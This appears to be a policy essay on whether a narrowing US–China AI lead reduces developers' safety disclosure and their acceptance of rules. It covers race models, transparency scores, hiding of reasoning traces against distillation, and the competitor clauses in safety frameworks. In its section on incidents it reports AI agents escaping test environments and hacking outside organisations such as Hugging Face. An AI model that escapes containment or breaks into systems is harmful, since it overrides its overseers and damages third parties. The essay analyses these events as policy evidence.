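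Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower never slows down while it is behind, so lasting joint restraint begins only once the two are level. If the leader is unwilling to give up its lead, or safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling (1960) for the underlying idea that rivals can restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome.

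*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty rest on a comparable exchange. In the model, when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A small gap plausibly undermines the pact because equals have little to teach each other. A bargain over technology transfer may therefore need a leader, while mutual restraint works better between equals.

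All of this assumes that each side would rather stop than race if the other also stops. The usual argument for racing denies this by treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes this, arguing that racing raises the risk of disaster and makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is mostly about how large and how widely shared the danger is. If the danger is small, or if one side thinks it is, being nearly level gives no reason to stop.

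Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper on cooperation in responsible AI development is often cited in this debate, but, as Fudenberg and Koh note, it contains no formal model. It therefore does not specify under what conditions a closer race becomes more dangerous.

### How well the assumptions fit the United States and China

Most of these models have two players, but at least half a dozen serious developers are competing in the real race. In *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. With enmity and μ both at 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Stafford and his co-authors also suspect that more competitors would weaken the restraint between equally matched rivals, since each would be less likely to win by waiting.

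In the race model with more than two teams, how cautious the leader is depends on its lead over the second-place team, which may be in the same country. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 1.4 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.2 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model. By the race model's logic, OpenAI gave Anthropic more reason to cut corners on safety than Moonshot did.

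Enmity could reverse this, because a Chinese developer that minded losing to Anthropic much more than OpenAI does would be more willing to take risks to win. If Δ/e is applied to each rival separately, K3's developer would constrain Anthropic more than OpenAI does only if its enmity were at least 3.7 times OpenAI's (5.2 divided by 1.4). That is possible if governments treat the contest as a matter of national survival. But if the main pressure is domestic, a law that binds all American companies could relieve most of it whatever China does, and a wider lead over China would do little to make those companies more careful.

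The formal models also assume that rivals know the size of the gap, or at least how likely each possible size is. Published estimates for a single Chinese AI model differ by several months, and outsiders can't test the models that American companies use only internally. Governments therefore know something between what the public and private cases assume, and could overestimate a rival's strength, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s.

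It is equally unclear how decisive the race is. Companies now release new models every few months, and many of these models earn money immediately, so the race looks more like a long competition than a short contest for a single prize. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a small lead could matter far more, and the results for highly decisive races would apply. Losing control of a powerful system also fits the description of a shared disaster better than a faulty product does, because a faulty product mainly harms its maker and customers.

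The models fit the US–China race least well in assuming that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Armstrong and his co-authors fix each team's capability in advance, and Fudenberg and Koh let the follower advance at full speed even when the leader has paused. Chinese developers, however, gain some of their speed from following American ones, so an American pause would probably slow them too. If it halved their speed, for instance, they would need twelve months instead of six to close a six-month gap. In that case, the models would overstate what the leader loses by slowing down.

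When rivals can learn from the leader, a leader that publishes its methods or lets rivals query its best model freely reduces its lead, and with it the level of safety it can maintain without falling behind. A developer under pressure from a close follower would therefore have a reason to keep its methods secret. This reason does not extend to its safety record, because rivals can learn little from it.

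## What developers have disclosed

American developers disclosed less about how they build their models in 2025 than in 2024. In the summer of 2026, however, several published accounts of serious accidents involving their models. Fear of close Chinese rivals could explain both, because accident reports give rivals little to copy. But some of the secrecy began before DeepSeek-R1 was released, and American companies that face the same Chinese competition disclose very different amounts.

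### What a rival can use

Technical detail includes a model's size, design, training data and methods, and the computing power used to build it. A rival can copy some of this directly, so a developer with a small lead has a clear reason to withhold it. Safety findings are the results of tests for dangerous behaviour and reports of incidents. They help a rival very little, but disclosing them can bring lawsuits and bad press. Confidential access means letting a government or an outside evaluator examine a model or internal records that the public doesn't see. Rivals gain nothing from it unless somebody leaks, though testing before a release can delay it.

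If a small lead makes developers secretive, they would likely cut back on publishing technical detail first. They would likely keep disclosing safety findings much as before, and restrict confidential access only where it delays a release. A company that withholds all three equally is probably worried about something other than copying, or sees no benefit in openness.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

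*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the best measure of disclosure over time. University researchers launched the index in October 2023, partly to track whether developers become more or less open. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's leading model and award a point for each one that the company's disclosures answer. In the latest edition, 34 questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers score every answer separately, and companies can then contest the result or disclose more.

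*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives developers an average score of 40.7, down 17 points from 58 in 2024. The average in 2023 was 37. The Index changed a great deal between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so the fall alone doesn't show that developers became much more secretive in the year R1 was released.

Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made several old ones stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

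The list of companies also changed in 2025, when Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with low scores. Without them, the average would have been 49. Fourteen of the 19 developers contacted for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) sent in their own reports, compared with seven of 23 a year later. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Many used the 2024 reports to publish information for the first time, which explains much of that year's rise.

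Amazon's score fell 2 points, Anthropic's 5, Google's 6, OpenAI's 14, Meta's 29 and the French company Mistral's 37. IBM scored 95 under the stricter questions, a gain of at least 10 points, since no company had scored above 85 the year before.

There are too few questions in common to rank the items by how far they fell. But Wan and colleagues report that fewer companies described the stages and aims of their training, and that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it had used. Disclosure was weakest on the size and make-up of training data, where the average company answered 15% of the questions.

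The table shows the 2025 results for seven US and Chinese companies. Each percentage is the share of questions on a topic that the company answered. Wan and colleagues give inconsistent totals for Anthropic and Meta, so the table uses the ones that fit the overall average. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba are calculated from their joint average and the number of questions on which they differ.

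| Company | Total score | Model design | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
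| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic said almost nothing about how they build their models but a fair amount about risks and safeguards, as companies that feared being copied would. DeepSeek and Alibaba did the reverse, as companies that are behind and trying to win users might. Fear of copying can't explain why xAI said almost as little about risks as about its methods.

None of the 13 companies in the Index said how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. That information would settle much of the dispute over how much contamination inflates scores on public tests.

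### Training code and safety scores

Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without their training code and only four with fully open-source code. Outside researchers need such code to reproduce results, audit how a company built its model and check its safety claims.

The count is global and does not measure American secrecy alone. China produced 30 of the 95 models, so at least half of the Chinese models must be among the 80 released without training code. The trend also began well before R1. Most notable models already came without training code in 2023, and Stanford HAI's chart appears to put the 2024 figure at 80 of 98, almost the same share as in 2025.

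OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training time for several of their largest models. This makes the gap harder to study. Stanford HAI estimates that American models still use more computing power than Chinese ones, but it can't fully confirm this without these figures.

Developers disclose much more about what their models can do than about their safety and fairness. According to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's findings, nearly all leading developers publish results on common ability tests. On the safety and fairness tests that Stanford tracked, only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two published scores. Developers also use their own safety tests, so a company may have tested a model even if it has no published scores on these. But without shared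 scores, outsiders can't easily compare one model's safety with another's.

### Why American developers hide their models' reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. In September 2024, OpenAI showed users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, a summary of these steps instead of the full text, and named competitive advantage among its reasons. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarising the longest passages with Claude 4 that May. ChinaTalk reports that both companies now hide the full reasoning.

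Developers explained their latest protections in autumn 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic describing transcripts of Claude's reasoning as "the most valuable kind of data" for training a copy. Anthropic also said it had turned away significant revenue by blocking suspected copiers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic cited national security and accused Z.ai of trying to copy Claude's abilities while developing GLM-5.3.

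OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* puts more weight on safety. A model trained on another's outputs could learn advanced skills in cybersecurity or biology without acquiring the original's safeguards, and could then help with attacks that the original would refuse. OpenAI also mentions concerns about intellectual property. In its experiments, models trained on another model's exact reasoning learned more about coding and cybersecurity than models trained on summaries of that reasoning.

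OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their protections against copying work. OpenAI says that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's defenses reduce the data copiers collect by 90–99%. No outside body appears to have checked either company's figures.

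The commercial and safety arguments support the same policy, because a copy without safeguards is both a danger and a competitor, so the policy alone isn't evidence of which argument mattered more. But Anthropic openly names a Chinese company as a reason for its protections, which is the most direct evidence that competition with China reduces disclosure. OpenAI's original decision is weaker evidence because it came four months before R1.

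In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects to hiding models' reasoning because users pay for this text and need it to supervise models that work on their own. He concedes that a chain of thought is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that a model has stopped following instructions. Without the full reasoning, outside researchers who see a model do something harmful must also rely on the developer's summary to learn why. A developer could avoid this problem by showing the full reasoning to selected evaluators while still keeping it from rivals.

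### Chinese developers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its design and test it without the developer's permission. DeepSeek also disclosed how long R1's final training run took, what hardware it used and how it divides computing power within the company. As is typical of open releases, it did not disclose the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

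Chinese companies publish much less about safety. Alibaba and DeepSeek answered none of the Transparency Index's questions on monitoring after release, such as how to report a security incident. Neither said what level of risk would be too high for a release. They had the same result on 88 of the 100 questions. Neither company replied to the survey for the AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, prepared in 2026, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

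xAI and Mistral did not reply to the survey either, so the silence was not limited to Chinese companies. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in July that DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all received an F in the resulting grades, while Anthropic received the best grade, a C+. The grades cover safety as a whole and rely partly on what companies tell the institute, so a company that ignores the survey may look worse than it is.

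Wan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that some of their scoring questions may assume Western practices, although they had a Chinese speaker carry out an extra search. Chinese companies may, for instance, report to their government through channels that an American research team would not recognise. An index of public information can't measure what companies in either country share confidentially with their governments.

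Some Chinese developers, including ByteDance (Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview) and Alibaba (Qwen 3.6 Plus), also withheld the weights of their best models in 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing theirs that summer.

A narrower gap could have encouraged Chinese developers to close their models. A company that gives its model away to win users has less need to do so once the model can compete on quality. But Chinese developers also need money, and a closed model is easier to charge for. Whatever the motive, outsiders lose more when a Chinese developer closes a model than when OpenAI or Anthropic does, because the Chinese developer is likely to have published few safety results.

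However, Mozilla noted in September that a major American lab had resumed publishing weights. This was probably Meta, which released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August.

### Incident reports and outside evaluators

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported that their models had escaped from test environments, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Some of the models then hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. These reports show that companies in a close race will sometimes publish serious and embarrassing failures.

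The companies were not entirely free to keep quiet, however, because when a model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may disclose it first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Accidents that stay inside a company would be a better test of its willingness to disclose, but outsiders don't know how many there are.

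OpenAI also let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own reports on it. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and it studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI thus showed outside reviewers the kind of reasoning text that it hides from the public, despite close competition.

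In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this kind of commitment between close rivals, and the evaluators need not reveal a company's methods. How much the evaluators add to disclosure will depend on what they may see and whether they can publish it without the company's approval.

The promise would also extend the practice of naming the outside parties paid to evaluate risks, which only five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index followed in 2025. Those five included Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, Meta, xAI or Alibaba.

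No Chinese developer is known to have published a comparable incident report that summer. In August, the American company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not immediately comment. Comparing Moonshot with American companies is not quite fair, because Moonshot may have known little about the escape. K3 was in somebody else's test and did not try to break into other companies' websites, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what the model does on other people's machines.

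### Did the smaller gap reduce disclosure?

The timing is partly consistent with the idea that developers disclose less as the gap narrows. The Transparency Index reached its highest average in May 2024, when Chinese models were much further behind US models on the Epoch Capabilities Index than they were at R1's release. Disclosure was lower in the next edition, which covered the leading models of May 2025. But this is only one decline, and the two editions used mostly different questions.

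The lag grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026, so a second set of results would help, but there is no later edition. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, still treated the 2025 results as the latest. The incident reports came out after the lag had shrunk, but their number depends on how many accidents happened and on laws that require disclosure, as well as on how willing companies were to report them.

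The likely reasons for secrecy differ by subject. Wan and colleagues link silence about training data to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. They think companies withhold details of their computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage, and withhold the results of risk tests because customers harmed by a model could use them in court. Of the developers that declined to take part in the Index, one said its staff were too busy, and another said such transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses. None of the explanations that Wan and colleagues report involves China.

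A company's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of its motives, since it may prefer to cite safety or national security over profit. Still, companies mention China mainly in connection with distillation. If Chinese competition were also the main reason for withholding training data, companies willing to accuse Chinese rivals of copying would have little reason not to say so.

Companies facing the same Chinese competition disclosed different amounts. Anthropic's total was more than three times xAI's, and Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company values it. Their best example, IBM, is weaker evidence about frontier companies, because IBM does not compete with DeepSeek to build the most capable model and its business customers have reason to ask what went into the models they buy.

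Competition could also have reduced disclosure at every company while leaving some more open than others. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all lost points in 2025, which is consistent with a shared pressure, but stricter questions would also have lowered their scores. Mistral lost the most although it is French, perhaps because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

Even without pressure from China, competition between American companies would lead developers to disclose little about their training methods and be relatively open about risks. A description of a training method is as useful to OpenAI as it is to Moonshot, and OpenAI is Anthropic's closer rival.

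Researchers could separate these causes by applying the 2025 questions to models from 2024 and 2026. If developers disclosed less technical detail each time China's lag shrank and more each time it grew, while their disclosure about risks stayed the same, Chinese competition would be a much stronger explanation than lawsuits or domestic rivalry.

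## What developers have accepted by way of rules

Several American developers have reserved the right to do less on safety if their rivals do less. But they publicly supported more regulation in 2026 than in 2025, while strong Chinese models kept appearing. Most of the rules they have accepted require them to publish information, run tests or let outsiders check their work. They are more divided over rules that would slow them down, and the lead over China has more influence on their positions on those rules.

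### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such a framework sets out the safeguards that each dangerous ability requires. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to stop work if the safeguards weren't ready.

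Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it now only recommends the security standard designed to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. That standard matters especially to a company worried about losing its lead to China, because theft could quickly erase the lead.

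An appendix lists three situations in which a competitor's position or conduct would commit Anthropic to do more.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
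| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's July 2026 version sets a demanding standard for "highly capable": a model must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, probably because of automated research. Anthropic isn't known to have declared that any of its models meets this standard.

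The appendix doesn't define "competitor" or name any country, so the word appears to include Chinese developers. On that reading, a single Chinese company could, like an American one, release Anthropic from both promises to delay. If the company were close behind, Anthropic would have no significant lead. If it also published no convincing safety case, Anthropic could not say that all its competitors had one.

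The old pledge also had exceptions. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this in a much more ordinary case, when a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has therefore moved from strict precautions that it could loosen if a rival was careless to weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind.

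Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to believe the company was committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter on his post recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding.

Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still prefer it to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally,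 but it still writes them itself and decides what to leave out.

### Would four, seven or nine months be enough?

Anthropic has not said how many months make a lead significant. Most published estimates put the Chinese lag at four to nine months, so the threshold could decide whether the clause applies.

If Chinese companies are Anthropic's only competitors and keep up their pace while Anthropic makes no progress, each month of delay shortens Anthropic's lead by a month. The clause stops applying when the lead is no longer significant, so the longest delay it can require in this case is the initial lead minus the smallest lead that is still significant.

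| Smallest lead that counts | Longest delay with a four-month lead | With a seven-month lead | With a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month | 3 months |
| 12 months | none | none | none |

Amodei's public remarks suggest which row is closest to his view. In November 2026 he called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on his proposals, reports the remark. If six weeks matter that much, Anthropic would probably regard seven or nine months as significant. Four months is doubtful, since the clause also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and most estimates of the gap are uncertain by a month or more.

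In practice, none of these leads over China would be enough, because OpenAI and Google are also competitors and, by Amodei's account, are usually within a few months of Anthropic. A larger lead over China would not affect the clause unless Anthropic also pulled ahead of those two companies.

The clause does not limit what Anthropic may do voluntarily. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause even where the clause doesn't apply. It then postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Google had meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's written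 commitments now depend more on what its rivals do than they did in 2025, but the company still slowed down while a close rival kept releasing models.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, three months after the release of DeepSeek-R1. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

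OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival releases, not on the size of OpenAI's lead. It doesn't mention China, but "another frontier AI developer" could easily be a Chinese one. For instance, British and American testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, blocked none of their cyber tasks. It is less clear whether K3 was dangerous enough to count as a high-risk system.

The promised limits are weakest when the rival's model is open-weight. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI can argue that another such model adds little to the overall risk. Even light safeguards would also be more protective than none. OpenAI is not known to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

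Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework of the same month, the company would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and Meta could not reduce the danger. A model that gave people no more help than an existing Chinese one would arguably not "uniquely enable" such an outcome. Neither company limited its wording to competitors from a particular country.

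### From voluntary cooperation to calls for a national law

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, citing DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also asked for federal protection from the growing number of state AI laws and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return.

US developers split over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, although Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Because all five faced the same Chinese competition, it can't explain their different choices.

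California's SB 53 also had a mixed reception. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and the governor signed it on 29 September. The law requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

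SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework when a rival catches up, but the company must publish its reasons within 30 days of any important change. Several companies have also written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian law and the European code, and its subjects include loss of control and the manipulation of public opinion. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

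New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it while asking for a federal law. But a political fund whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against one of the act's sponsors and argued that such state laws would help China win the AI race.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Eighteen months earlier it had offered voluntary cooperation, though it already wanted national rules. Amodei also wants a federal law, but as a minimum that states could exceed. He wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. This would rule out the arrangement in California's SB 813, which as first introduced in 2025 offered developers some legal protection if an approved private body certified their models.

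Developers have agreed most widely to the weakest rules. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies were willing to accept these duties in public, but their signatures are not evidence that they would accept a regulator with the power to delay a release.

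### Amodei's essay and the replies

Some employees at the companies supported the idea of slowing down before their chief executives endorsed it. By late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quotes its statement that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. This is a request for the means to slow down, which is more modest than a request for an immediate slowdown.

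Amodei went further in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier". His plan has three steps, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes it:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
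3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states, including China, where they can verify compliance.

The lead over China limits how much time the second step can gain by itself. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. But in November he described a lead of six to twelve months, and American companies could gain no more time than that without falling behind, unless the lead grew or Chinese companies slowed down too. He supports restrictions on chip exports, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation, all of which could hold Chinese developers back.

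His view of how much lead is enough has changed since R1. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build frontier or near-frontier models. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that he wanted export controls to preserve a two-year lead so that democracies could spend part of that time on safety. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pressing ahead. By November 2026 he believed the lead was much smaller than two years, yet he asked for more restraint than before. He now argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, thezvi reports.

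In November, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first.

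Anthropic's rivals quickly supported the September essay. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Altman was more cautious with his staff. He told them OpenAI was open to slowing down but he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. He could have meant American competitors, Chinese ones or both. Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A company can delay its own model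 without an agreement, but no outsider can then hold it to that decision.

The Chinese reaction made Amodei's third step look harder to achieve. Alberto reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Amodei's support for chip controls, which he thinks would give democracies time to slow down, also gives Beijing a reason to distrust the offer of cooperation.

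### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai joined American and European companies in promising to publish the level of risk at which it would not develop or release a model. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and can't do.

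These commitments resemble those of American companies, but outsiders have little information to check them against. Z.ai is not known to have published the thresholds it promised, and the Transparency Index found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. No independent audit of the seventeen companies' promises appears to be public.

Outsiders can test the models, and the results have been poor. Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested, because it did nothing to block dangerous information about biological weapons. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he is not neutral, but the British and American governments reached similar findings on K3's safeguards.

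Chinese companies follow binding rules at home. Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Those rules focus mainly on content and public opinion, so compliance with them is weak evidence that a company has controlled the risks that American frameworks cover.

### Did the gap make developers resist rules?

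If a smaller lead makes developers resist rules, they should have resisted most just after R1 and least in early 2026, when the Chinese lag peaked. The table lists the main episodes and the lag at the time of each, measured by how far the latest Chinese model to set a national record was behind Epoch AI's American trend line.

| Date | Chinese lag in months | What American developers did |
|---|---|---|
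| March 2025 | 2.2 | OpenAI cited DeepSeek and asked for protection from state laws |
| July to September 2025 | 4.1 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU code, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 |
| February 2026 | 7.3 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| September 2026 | 5.1 | OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, and six companies signed the White House accord |

The first two rows fit the claim, since companies accepted more rules as the lag grew. The last two don't, because Anthropic weakened its pledge when the Chinese lag was near its longest, and companies accepted more rules in September after the lag had shrunk. But four episodes are too few to establish a pattern, and companies act on the lead they think they have. Alberto argued in September that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. If executives privately agreed with him, their new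 willingness to accept rules would fit the claim.

Anthropic's decision to delay training in November is similarly ambiguous. It came when reports suggested that Chinese developers were falling behind, which would have made waiting less risky. But Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment.

Incidents explain the timing better. The employees' letter appeared within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI called for mandatory rules two weeks after the outside investigations into that attack. Amodei cited the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Although Meta's models had also escaped from a test environment that summer, Zuckerberg still saw no need for a general slowdown. Incidents can therefore make a company more willing to accept rules without making it want to slow down.

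Public pressure increased at the same time. Two safety researchers had left Anthropic shortly before the essay, both warning of a race to build superhuman AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing for the sale, according to Alberto. Marketing is a plausible motive for making a statement or signing a voluntary accord, but a weaker explanation for postponing the next model, since a delay could reduce a company's revenue just when investors are judging its prospects.

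The wish for a single national law explains OpenAI's position well. The company asked for national rules in March 2025, when it was stressing the Chinese threat, and again after its own agents caused a serious incident. The same wish can't explain Anthropic's position, because Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

Large companies could also favour regulation because it burdens smaller ones more. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes this accusation against Amodei's November proposals, arguing that laws aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Audits and embedded evaluators would take a larger share of a small developer's income, which partly supports his accusation. But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a waiting period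 for models that advance the frontier would mostly delay the leaders.

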